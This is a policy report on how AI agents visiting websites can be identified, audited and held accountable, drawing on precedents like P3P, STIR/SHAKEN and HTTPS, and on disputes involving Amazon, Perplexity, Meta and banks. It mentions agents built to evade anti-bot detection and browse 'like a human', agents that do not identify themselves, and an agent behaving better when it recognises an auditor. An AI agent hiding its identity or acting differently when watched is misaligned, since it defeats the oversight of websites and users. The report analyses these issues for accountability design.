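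Such a log can still contain false entries. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if one company runs both the registrar and the log, an attacker who breaks into it could forge entries. They suggest publishing the root on a separate ledger that the company doesn't control. Another project, TRACE, uses the processor to authenticate records of an agent's software, rules and use of tools, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの監査証拠を標準化 特定クラウドに依存しないオープン仕様「TRACE」*. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed it, and the Linux Foundation took it over in August 2026. An auditor could use such records to see which tools Northway's agent had used, but would need the wallet's records to see what the traveller approved.

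To audit the $200 rule, the auditor should start with the payments that airlines and hotels recorded. If she started with Northway's list of approvals, she would miss any payment made without approval. These invented payments come from four separate trips.

| Payment in the seller's records | Approval in the wallet's records | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| $480 at 2:33 p.m. | $480 at 2:32 p.m. | They match |
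| $300 at 4:10 p.m. | None | The agent didn't get approval |
| $520 at 6:05 p.m. | $480 at 6:04 p.m. | The price rose after approval |
| $260 at 9:00 p.m. | $260 at 9:20 p.m. | Approval came after payment |

Test purchases can uncover problems that haven't yet affected a customer. The auditor opens an ordinary account, asks for a $480 refundable flight, then refuses or ignores the approval request. She should use a normal card and address, because Northway could make the agent behave better if it recognised her.

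Services can report what an audit misses, such as an agent that keeps dropping held seats. Open Agent Registry's *agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026) asks people who complain about a domain to say what they saw and when, with evidence such as screenshots or log extracts. ANS also relies on independent monitors, which compare an agent's published records with the public log. To protect honest agents from false reports, the registrar must not act on a single report from one monitor and must confirm the mismatch itself. The monitors wouldn't detect a missing approval, so the airline would have to complain to Northway, the certifier or the wallet provider.

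### How many checks are enough?

Suppose 1 percent of labels are false and an auditor picks labels at random. Each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that *n* checks all find nothing is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false label, the auditor needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which first happens at 299 checks. If each check catches a false label only half the time, 0.99 becomes 0.995 and the auditor needs 598. If it catches one in ten, she needs 2,995. A careful check of a few hundred labels can therefore be worth more than a superficial check of thousands.

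The number of labels an auditor needs to check barely depends on how many exist, as long as there are many more than she checks. But a sample large enough to find one false label can still miss most of the others. If 100 of 10,000 labels are false, 299 perfect checks would find about three of them.

Deterring lies takes a different calculation. Suppose Northway gains $2 each time it falsely reports that a traveller approved a booking, because some travellers would have changed their minds. If it has to pay $500 whenever an auditor catches it, lying loses money on average when

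*p* × $500 > $2

where *p* is the chance of being caught. Northway should stop lying once that chance exceeds 0.4 percent. If each check catches half the lies, the auditor must check more than 0.8 percent of bookings, or just over 8,000 in a million. At $5 a check, that costs about 4 cents per booking.

By contrast, if 299 perfect checks were spread over a million bookings, the average penalty would be only 15 cents per lie. So an audit large enough to reveal a common problem can still be far too small to deter it.

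The fine also works only if Northway actually pays it. A certifier could hold a deposit, or an airline could write the fine into its contract, but neither helps against a deployer that has posted no deposit and disappears. If a lie gains $200, a $500 fine deters it only when the chance of being caught exceeds 40 percent. A spending limit in the traveller's wallet is better protection against lies that profitable than an audit is.

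### Revocation

When an audit finds a false label, the issuer has to cancel it and services have to find out. Under the ANS draft, the list of cancelled identity certificates should show the change within five minutes. That is much faster than Web Bot Auth, where websites can take up to a day to replace stored keys, but an agent that makes one payment a second could still make 300 in that time. An airline that checks the agent's status only once each morning could also keep trusting the cancelled label for up to a day, however quickly the list is updated.

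In disputed cases, an ANS registrar can first suppress an agent, so that directories stop listing it. The registrar can reverse this later, whereas revocation is permanent. Suppression works well against an agent that others find through a directory, such as one that sells hotel rooms. It is less effective against an AI travel agent that arrives at an airline's website uninvited, unless the airline also consults the log.

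Even an honest deployer can leave an unsafe version in use. When Northway registers version 4.3, version 4.2 stays active until Northway retires it, and the draft sets no deadline for doing so. If 4.2 has a bug in its approval step, Northway should revoke it at once. The airline can protect itself by refusing payments from that version without waiting for the registrar to act.

Services also need a rule for when they can't reach the log. Courtney and colleagues let the caller fall back on its certificate checks and record that it did so. That is acceptable for a fare search, but for a $480 payment the airline should wait or ask the traveller directly.

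### Gatekeepers and self-run agents

Any issuer that can withdraw trust can also decide which agents get to use the web. Agent Community objects that Cloudflare checks the signatures, decides who joins the list and sells the tools that websites use to act on it. New or unusual agents then start at a disadvantage. Agent Community does acknowledge that careful selection keeps the verified badge trustworthy. It also has an interest in the matter, because its website hosts the policies of Open Agent Registry, which is applying to run a ".agent" web domain.

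Cloudflare may have dropped the traffic minimum that kept out small agents. Its older *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, but the requirements published in July 2026 list no minimum.

The planned evidence of accountability could become a new obstacle for people who run their own agents. It makes sense for a company with thousands of customers, but a traveller who is the only user of her agent has no other users to police. Cloudflare's coalition on agent identity hadn't named its members when Rijo wrote about it in November, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone in it represented people like her.

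Cloudflare replies in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that it builds on open standards, which anyone can implement, and that websites choose their own identity providers. Laxman adds that the website's owner has the final say on what traffic to allow. Both points are true, but many owners will keep the default settings. According to Itdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots*, Cloudflare's defaults blocked agents on pages with advertisements from September 15, 2026.

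According to sysdesign-wiki's summary, *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare argues that anyone must be able to build their own device or browser and still use the web. By that test, its design would fail if approval from particular manufacturers became the only workable signal. The summary also argues that a system can have only two of three properties at once: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. A traveller with her own agent might therefore have to give up anonymity if she wants an airline to trust her without a company vouching for her.

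A public registry such as ANS looks more open. Its draft allows any organisation to run a registrar, and a supporter quoted by the Linux Foundation describes it as having "no gatekeeper". But people from GoDaddy currently hold three of the five seats on its steering committee. GoDaddy sells domain names and would gain if every agent needed one. An election must follow within 12 months, after which no company may hold half the seats or more.

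Competition among issuers also has a drawback. If services accept every registrar's certificates equally, a dishonest deployer will choose the laxest registrar. Services would have to track how often each issuer's labels turn out to be false and stop accepting labels from the worst issuers.

Free automated certificates offer a better answer to the gatekeeping objection. Websites already get them by proving to a computer that they control a domain, without an employee's approval. ANS uses the same automatic check for registration, so if registrars charged nothing, a traveller with a domain name could register her own agent without needing to make a thousand requests a day or have a compliance department. Fraudsters could register just as easily, so the certificate should give an agent only basic access. The airline could use it to recognise her agent when it returns and to slow the agent down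 if it searches too often. For the $480 ticket, the airline could still ask her to approve the payment through her existing account.

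## What happened to earlier labels that services relied on?

Registries and certifiers for agents have barely started work, so nobody knows how often their labels will be false. Researchers and regulators have checked the accuracy of many older labels, in which websites declared what they do with personal data, phone companies vouched for callers, and app developers listed the information their apps collect.

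### P3P

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a website state its privacy practices in code. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published it in 2002. With each cookie, a site could send a "compact policy", a string of short tokens such as TEL for telemarketing. Internet Explorer handled the cookie according to this policy. By default, it rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without a compact policy or if the policy indicated that the third party collected personal details without giving the user a choice.

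The browser had no way to check whether a site's code was true, so a site that might lose its cookies by sending an honest code, or no code, could keep them by sending a false one.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to check them for invalid, missing or contradictory tokens. They found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34 percent. Of the 100 most-visited websites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those had errors. Amazon's policy was the single made-up token "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's had been "HONK". Internet Explorer let through 98 percent of the faulty policies because it checked only for unacceptable combinations of tokens and ignored any it didn't recognise.

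Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but many sites had copied a code that would get their cookies accepted. One incomplete code, which Microsoft's support site recommended as a way around a cookie problem, appeared 2,756 times. Another, which appeared 4,360 times, came from a blog post promising that it "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". The software could not detect any errors in that code. Leon and colleagues looked for the written privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They found policies at only 15, and none matched the code. The true share of misleading codes was therefore probably well above 34 percent.

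Certification didn't make errors less common. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of them, also 34 percent, had errors. In a reply quoted by PogoWasRight, TRUSTe's president said the company required sites to attest for themselves that their codes matched their written policies. An airline should ask what a certifier has tested, since a seal on Northway's label might be based only on Northway's own statements.

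The threat of legal action made little difference either. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not taken action against any company over a false one.

### STIR/SHAKEN

The closest precedent for trust tiers is STIR/SHAKEN, a system for signing phone calls. It is meant to stop spoofing, in which callers display somebody else's number. Since June 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator, has required most phone companies to use it on their internet-based networks. The company that puts a call onto the network signs it and gives it one of three levels. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the level to help decide whether to block the call or mark it as suspicious.

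The table uses the level definitions in the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) and figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, and its data come from hundreds of phone companies that use the software.

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share of calls at this level that were robocalls |
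|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the link to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad | 7.8% |

The levels are somewhat informative, since a C-level call was about five times as likely as an A-level call to be a robocall. But A-level calls are far more common. They made up 33.8 percent of all calls in the data, compared with 8.0 percent for C-level calls. Together, these figures suggest that about 39 percent of the signed robocalls had the top level, A.

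The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) cites an industry figure that 48 percent of illegal calls have an A. It also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and health-care providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B. These figures are compatible with the 1.6 percent in the table because they measure the share of illegal calls that have these labels, whereas the table gives the share of A-level calls that are robocalls.

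One reason for false A's is that the company that signs a call also chooses its level, and its customer, the caller, wants an A so that the call is less likely to be blocked. TransNexus ranked signing companies by the share of their calls that were robocalls, and found that the worst ten gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed, so an A from one of them is little evidence that a call is legitimate. An airline that accepts oversight levels from deployers should keep a separate record for each deployer, because an average would hide the worst ones.

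Honest companies also make mistakes because they often don't know enough about the caller. A different company may have issued the phone number, or the caller may have bought the service through several resellers. The same could happen to Northway if a request reached its agent through a chain of other agents.

The best-known false A's came in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The caller ID showed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the calls onto the network, all with an A. The signatures were genuine, but according to the FCC, Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers, and nobody had checked.

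The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million. Lingo settled for $1 million, about $250 a call, and agreed to give an A only to calls from numbers it had issued itself, according to Telecompetitor. That is a good rule because a company can check its own records to see which numbers it has issued. In April 2026, the FCC proposed a larger fine, $4.5 million, against Voxbeam for a different reason. Voxbeam had accepted calls from a foreign company that wasn't in the FCC's database of approved phone companies, according to Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* (2026).

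The industry body that governs STIR/SHAKEN can stop a company from signing calls by having its authorisation revoked. The body's report on 2025 lists 99 revocations for unpaid fees, 99 for missing revenue data and seven after the FCC deleted a company's database entry (STI-GA, 2026). The body told the FCC that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked authorisations only for unpaid fees or missing data. It had contacted some companies about false levels, but they either corrected the problem in time or were reinstated afterwards. The FCC knew of no case in which the body had suspended or removed an issuer of signing certificates. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to require stricter vetting of phone companies and to set out in its own rules what a company must do before assigning each level.

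Signatures have been more useful for finding out who carried a call. STI-GA reports that investigators can trace calls faster because each signature identifies the phone company that originated the call. The FCC can then act against companies that refuse to cooperate. On November 13, 2026, it removed eight companies from its database for ignoring questions about suspected illegal calls, and other phone companies had two days to block their traffic. Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025.

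Even a truthful A attestation shows only that the caller is entitled to use the number, not that the call is honest. In July 2026, 49 state attorneys general warned the FCC that scammers had adapted to caller-ID protections by using real or easily obtained numbers (National Law Review, *FCC and 49 State Attorneys General Dial Up Attention on Robocall Compliance*, 2026). Web Bot Auth signatures likewise don't show whether a bot's request is honest.

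The share of phone calls that arrived signed rose from 44.4 percent in December 2025 to 54.8 percent in August 2026, according to TransNexus. A phone company that blocked every unsigned call would still lose nearly half its incoming calls, many of them from ordinary people.

### App privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each app in its store. The label lists what data the app collects and why. Apple states that it has not verified this information.

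In *Lalaine* (2022), Xiao, Li and colleagues ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data the apps sent over the internet with their labels. They found false or incomplete labels on 3,423 apps, or 67 percent. That rate can't be applied to the whole store, because the researchers selected apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies. On the other hand, their software missed about 39 percent of the problems that people found by using apps.

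Developers didn't always know that their labels were wrong. Most apps include ready-made code from other companies, for example to show advertisements or count users, and developers have to declare the data that this code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides that suppliers of such code wrote to help developers fill in the label, and found that 14 were incomplete, incorrect or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare this.

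Other errors made the developer look better. In 347 cases, the label listed the purpose of collecting data as making the app work when the data was used for advertising.

Some labels claimed that the app collected no data. According to *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), 80.2 percent of these apps contained code for tracking users, and 68.6 percent contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran, compared with 91.4 percent of apps that disclosed collecting data. A "no data" label was therefore usually false, although apps with that label did track users somewhat less.

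More recent audits have found similar problems. *PrivPRISM* (2026) analysed about 5,000 Android games and found code that accessed the player's location in 98.3 percent of them, but fewer than 40 percent declared this in their labels. Part of this gap may be legitimate, because an app can use a location on the phone without sending it to anyone. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording what 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset sent over the network during 20 minutes of use. It found at least one undisclosed or wrongly disclosed transfer in 188 apps, or 58 percent. That figure includes errors in privacy policies and in a file for Apple's reviewers, as well as in the labels.

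### Extended-validation certificates and HTTPS

Unlike an ordinary HTTPS certificate, an extended-validation certificate names the company behind the site. A certificate authority checks official records before issuing one. Browsers began to support these certificates in 2007 and displayed the company's name in green next to the address.

The company names that browsers showed in the address bar were usually accurate, but they didn't protect people. In 2017, security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name for less than $200 in total. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware, so both names were genuine and a visitor couldn't tell them apart. Google's researchers later hid the company name from some Chrome users and found that most measures of those users' behaviour didn't change. In autumn 2019,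 Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar and into a panel that few people open.

Ordinary HTTPS certificates did much better. They show only that a site's operator controls its web address, which a computer can check automatically. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has issued them for free since late 2015. Browsers then put pressure on sites without certificates, and from July 2018 Chrome marked every unencrypted page "Not secure". The share of pages that Firefox loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40 percent at the end of 2015 to about 80 percent in early 2020.

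Browser makers also policed the issuers. Symantec had been one of the largest certificate authorities, but it repeatedly broke the rules for issuing certificates, so in 2018 Chrome stopped accepting those from its old system. Website owners who used them had to replace them or lose visitors.

HTTPS succeeded at protecting connections, but it doesn't show whether a website is honest. Most phishing sites now have valid certificates too. In 2023 Chrome replaced its padlock icon with a neutral one, partly because many people thought the padlock meant a site was trustworthy.

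### Why HTTPS succeeded

| Label | Who chose what it claimed | Who checked the claim beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | The website | Nobody | 34% of policies had detectable errors |
| STIR/SHAKEN level | The caller's phone company | The same company, if anyone | 48% of illegal calls had the top level, by one estimate |
| App privacy label | The developer | Nobody | 67% of a selected group of apps had errors |
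| Extended validation | The company, from its official records | A certificate authority | Usually accurate, but visitors ignored it |
| Ordinary HTTPS | The website, by naming its address | A certificate authority's software | Accurate and almost universal |

The most important difference between these labels is whether someone other than the party that benefited from the claim checked it. P3P codes were free to publish and a browser acted on them automatically, but nobody checked them, so websites benefited from publishing false ones. An airline would repeat this mistake if it gave faster access to every agent labelled "supervised" without any check that the label was true.

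Narrow claims, such as that someone controls a web address or approved a $480 payment, are much easier to check independently. Labels like "well supervised" and "book travel" are broader and harder to check, more like P3P codes.

Someone must also act when a label is missing or false. Browsers warned people away from sites without valid certificates and stopped accepting certificates from an issuer that broke the rules. Free certificates made this strictness practical, because even the owner of a tiny website could comply. The governing body for phone signatures, by contrast, mostly revoked authorisations over paperwork and money.

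### How agents differ

Some of the differences favour agent labels. Extended validation failed largely because people didn't look at the company name, but an airline's software can check the company's name and registration number on every label. The airline also has a stronger reason to care about false labels than Microsoft had with P3P. Microsoft lost nothing if Internet Explorer accepted a false code, although the user lost some privacy, whereas an airline that accepts a false label may have to refund a ticket. That gives it a reason to record which issuers' labels go with bad sales.

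Other differences make agents harder to label. Control of a web address usually lasts for months, while an agent's tools, instructions and spending limit can change during a conversation. Researchers could audit apps by running them on their own devices and recording what the apps sent. Northway's agent runs on Northway's servers, where an outside researcher can't see its approval step, and it may act differently when given the same request twice. The audits of apps and websites looked for data that left a device or codes that broke a published rule, but a traveller who approves a payment without reading it leaves no comparable trace.

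Agent labels would also be harder to enforce. A few browser makers could push almost every website towards HTTPS, because a site that refused would lose visitors. The FCC can cut off a phone company because its calls have to pass through other companies, which must obey the FCC. Nobody has that kind of control over agents. If an airline turns away an agent because it has no label, the agent can still log in with the traveller's password.

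## Do agents identify themselves, and must they?

Most well-known agents have no published policy of identifying themselves to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. An agent can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented policy of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
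| Publish a stable user-agent string and the internet addresses they use | 7 |
| Use a string like Chrome's and a home or local internet address | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 |

The agent that signed was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues read documents and didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it. At the other extreme, the company behind Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

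Signing has spread since then. According to Srinivasan, Visa and Mastercard had joined OpenAI in signing agent traffic by January 2026. CHEQ, a security vendor, lists Shopify as joining in May and Google in June. But Google signs only some requests from some of its agents, and Search Engine Journal reports that Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and user-agent strings.

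Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents is growing quickly. It has 800 entries and receives 50 applications a week. At that rate it will receive 2,600 applications in a year, more than three times its current number of entries. That figure overstates the growth in labelled agents, because the directory also lists crawlers and Cloudflare rejects some applicants.

Most shops still can't tell what is visiting them. Research by PYMNTS found that only 23 percent of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic.

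### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon alleged that it couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from a person's, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley.

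Amazon argues that an app that shops for customers should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also accused Amazon of wanting customers to see advertisements, which agents ignore (The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Amazon does have a lot to lose, since its advertising revenue was $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026).

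In March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from customers' accounts, on the ground that Amazon had refused permission and the customers' consent couldn't replace it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on August 4. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. That word refers to a person, and the assistant is a tool.
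2. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
3. It is therefore the user who accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon is unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

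The decision is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, and the case continues. The judges left open whether they would treat an agent differently if it had more autonomy or contacted Amazon's servers directly, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). How closely a user supervises an agent could therefore affect who is liable, but the judges didn't say how much supervision would be enough.

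Amazon can still sue for breach of contract. In an earlier case, LinkedIn failed to use the same anti-hacking law to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ's conduct.

### Amazon and Meta

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and it had more than 5 million downloads by the end of the month, according to Help Net Security. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse away from its store and blocked the agent when the talks failed, as Bishop (2026) reported on September 20 in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a warning that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms.

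Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Amazon's complaints that Meta hadn't asked permission, that its agent Muse didn't identify itself and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. According to Meta, Muse also asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, and a second agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online.

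Stronger proof of these safeguards might have answered the complaint about passwords, but not Amazon's demand that Meta respect its refusal. Amazon might also have blocked Muse even if Meta had identified it. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, although both companies sign at least some of their agents' requests. Amazon's own shopping agent, Buy for Me, buys from other companies' websites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out.

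The Perplexity ruling may not protect Meta. Meta says Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine, a simulated computer. If that machine is on Meta's servers and contacts Amazon directly, Amazon could argue that Meta itself is accessing the store.

### JPMorgan Chase and other banks

On October 13, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for customers and the bank. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, he warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents. The bank confirmed the same day that it already blocks agents from operating retail accounts. It hasn't set a date for safeguards that would let agents act directly, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

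One argument against the block is that customers chose to share their passwords. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says a banking source told Reuters that such activity isn't automatically unauthorised, and that no report has confirmed that a customer lost money. The banks also have deposits to protect. JPMorgan is itself testing Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, so it evidently accepts software that moves customers' money if the bank controls it.

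The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so the figure doesn't show how many got in.

Bank of America comes closest to a rule based on oversight. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account (IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*). Under such a rule, the bank could accept a transfer from an autonomous agent if the customer had approved it. The bank is restricting agents' access while it works out who would pay for their mistakes.

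### Amazon's and eBay's terms

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) have a section on agents, which they define as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. PPC Land found the section still in the version of August 14, 2026. An agent must:

- put its name in the user-agent string of every request, in the form "Agent/[agent name]"
- not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing and browsing, or solve CAPTCHAs
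- answer truthfully if asked whether it is a human or a computer
- stay away if Amazon has asked it to.

Amazon's rules clearly require an agent to identify itself, but the identifying string is a weak label because it is unsigned. The same rules apply whether or not the agent asks its user before paying, so Northway gains nothing at Amazon from its $200 rule.

eBay's user agreement seems to go further. Since February 20, 2026, it has banned "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", unless eBay gives permission. A reader might conclude that an agent is welcome if its user reviews each order. But Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new clauses together, and the old one already banned all "automated means" of using the site without permission. The new words only give examples of such means. An agent that asks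 the traveller to review every order is still automated, so it still needs permission.

Conversely, eBay could permit an agent that never asks a person for approval. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* names OpenAI as having permission. The clause may show which agents eBay most wants to stop, but access depends on a deal with eBay.

### What the law requires

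Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If Northway's agent telephones a hotel in Lisbon, the clerk should learn that the caller is an AI. If the agent sends the same booking to the hotel's website, only software receives it, and the article doesn't clearly require any disclosure. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Those marks identify content, so the hotel couldn't use them to find out who is asking for a room.

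Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them, with stronger measures for more autonomous systems (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*). The Act counts uses such as credit scoring and hiring as high-risk, but its list doesn't include booking flights. A bank whose lending agent falls under Article 14 has to provide the oversight, but the article doesn't require it to describe that oversight in a label for other companies' websites.

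European payment law is more demanding. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally check two independent factors, such as the customer's phone and fingerprint, before an online payment. The resulting code is valid for one amount and one payee. If the traveller approves €480 and the agent tries to pay €520, the code fails. Banks can skip the check for some payments, including many below €30.

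This resembles Northway's approval step, except that the traveller's bank enforces it. It works only if the agent doesn't control the authentication factors. The airline learns that the bank authenticated the traveller, but not whether an agent chose the flight.

The directive also contains the closest thing to a compulsory label. A licensed company that reads a customer's bank account or starts payments from it must identify itself to the bank each time, and detailed EU rules require it to use a digital certificate. A deployer whose agent does either for customers may need such a licence. The certificate names the company but not the agent instance or its oversight level.

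Rules elsewhere mostly protect people from being misled by a business's AI. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer asks. Neither law was written for a customer's own agent visiting a shop. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels and hidden data on AI-generated content. Like the marks under Article 50, this labelling doesn't identify an agent to a website.

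US bank regulators have also left a gap, because their guidance on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Guda and colleagues. A US shopping agent's clearest duty to identify itself therefore comes from a website's own terms.

### When honesty costs access

Suppose Northway earns $5 from each completed booking. If it labels its agent, websites admit the agent with probability *a*. If it doesn't, they detect and block the agent with probability *c*. The label pays when

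*a* × $5 > (1 − *c*) × $5

or, more simply, when *a* is greater than 1 − *c*. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's product caught one agent in seven. At that rate, Northway should label its agent only if websites admit more than 86 percent of labelled agents. If they caught 90 percent of unlabelled agents, admitting just over 10 percent of labelled ones would be enough.

Penalties also encourage deployers to label their agents. If each detection costs Northway $20 in legal fees and closed accounts, Northway earns more by labelling its agents than by hiding them once websites admit 29 percent of labelled agents, even if the websites catch only one unlabelled agent in seven. But a website that refuses every agent gives deployers no reason to use a label there unless hiding costs them more than it earns. Amazon's terms require an agent to give its name, and Amazon can then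 use the name to turn it away.

### Why silence doesn't look bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that companies with good news will disclose it even if no law requires them to. Suppose four agents make equal numbers of bookings with an airline, and 1, 3, 5 and 11 percent of their bookings go wrong. The airline gives faster access to agents it considers safer. It knows that all four are agents, but it must treat those that don't disclose their rate as average.

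| Round | Agents still silent | Average rate of bad bookings among them | Agents that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, 3%, 5% and 11% | 5% | 1% and 3% |
| 2 | 5% and 11% | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% | None |

Each disclosure makes the remaining silent agents look worse, until only the worst is silent and the airline knows what that means.

The argument depends on several conditions. The most important is that the airline notices when an agent is silent, and this fails here because an unlabelled agent can pass as a person. Suppose people make 9,500 of the airline's 10,000 bookings, with 1 percent going wrong, and the four agents make the other 500. If the airline can't tell them apart, it sees a single group in which 1.2 percent of bookings go wrong. Only the best agent has a lower rate than that, and it would gain very little by disclosing it. Once it has done so, the rate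 for everyone else is still 1.2 percent, so the 3 percent agent has no reason to follow and the process stops after one step.

Another condition is that the company running the service must want what the good agent offers. An agent that compares prices perfectly and never commits fraud still skips Amazon's advertisements, so proof of its quality doesn't help it with Amazon.

An agent's favorable claims about itself must be verifiable, but bad agents can make the same claims as good ones about their purpose and whether the user is paying attention. Proof also has to be cheap. Adding a signature costs little, but auditing every new version could cost a small deployer more than it earns from better access.

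Finally, the service has to read the disclosure and act on it. A shop that doesn't check signatures will treat a signed agent like any other visitor.

Better detection would fix the first of these problems, because services could then tell people apart from agents that don't identify themselves. It would also help services that want to keep all agents out.

### Why some deployers sign anyway

One reason to sign is to protect a name that others misuse. Scrapers often pretend to be Google's crawler, and a website operator who catches one may become suspicious of the real crawler too. Google's signature lets the operator tell the real crawler from the fakes. A little-known deployer gets less from this, since nobody bothers to impersonate it.

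Signing also makes negotiated access easier to enforce. If eBay permits one company's agent and bans the rest, it needs a reliable way to recognise that agent. Sellers also need to know who is paying, and Srinivasan traces much of the new identity technology to that need.

Most businesses also have more to lose by refusing agents than Amazon does. Amazon's block is unlikely to affect its total sales much because people still rarely buy through agents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. A smaller shop can't count on its customers coming back without their agents. Descope makes this argument to promote its software for admitting agents, but some large companies seem to agree. By October 9, OpenAI, Visa and 33 others had joined the Personal Agent Protocol as design partners, according to PYMNTS.

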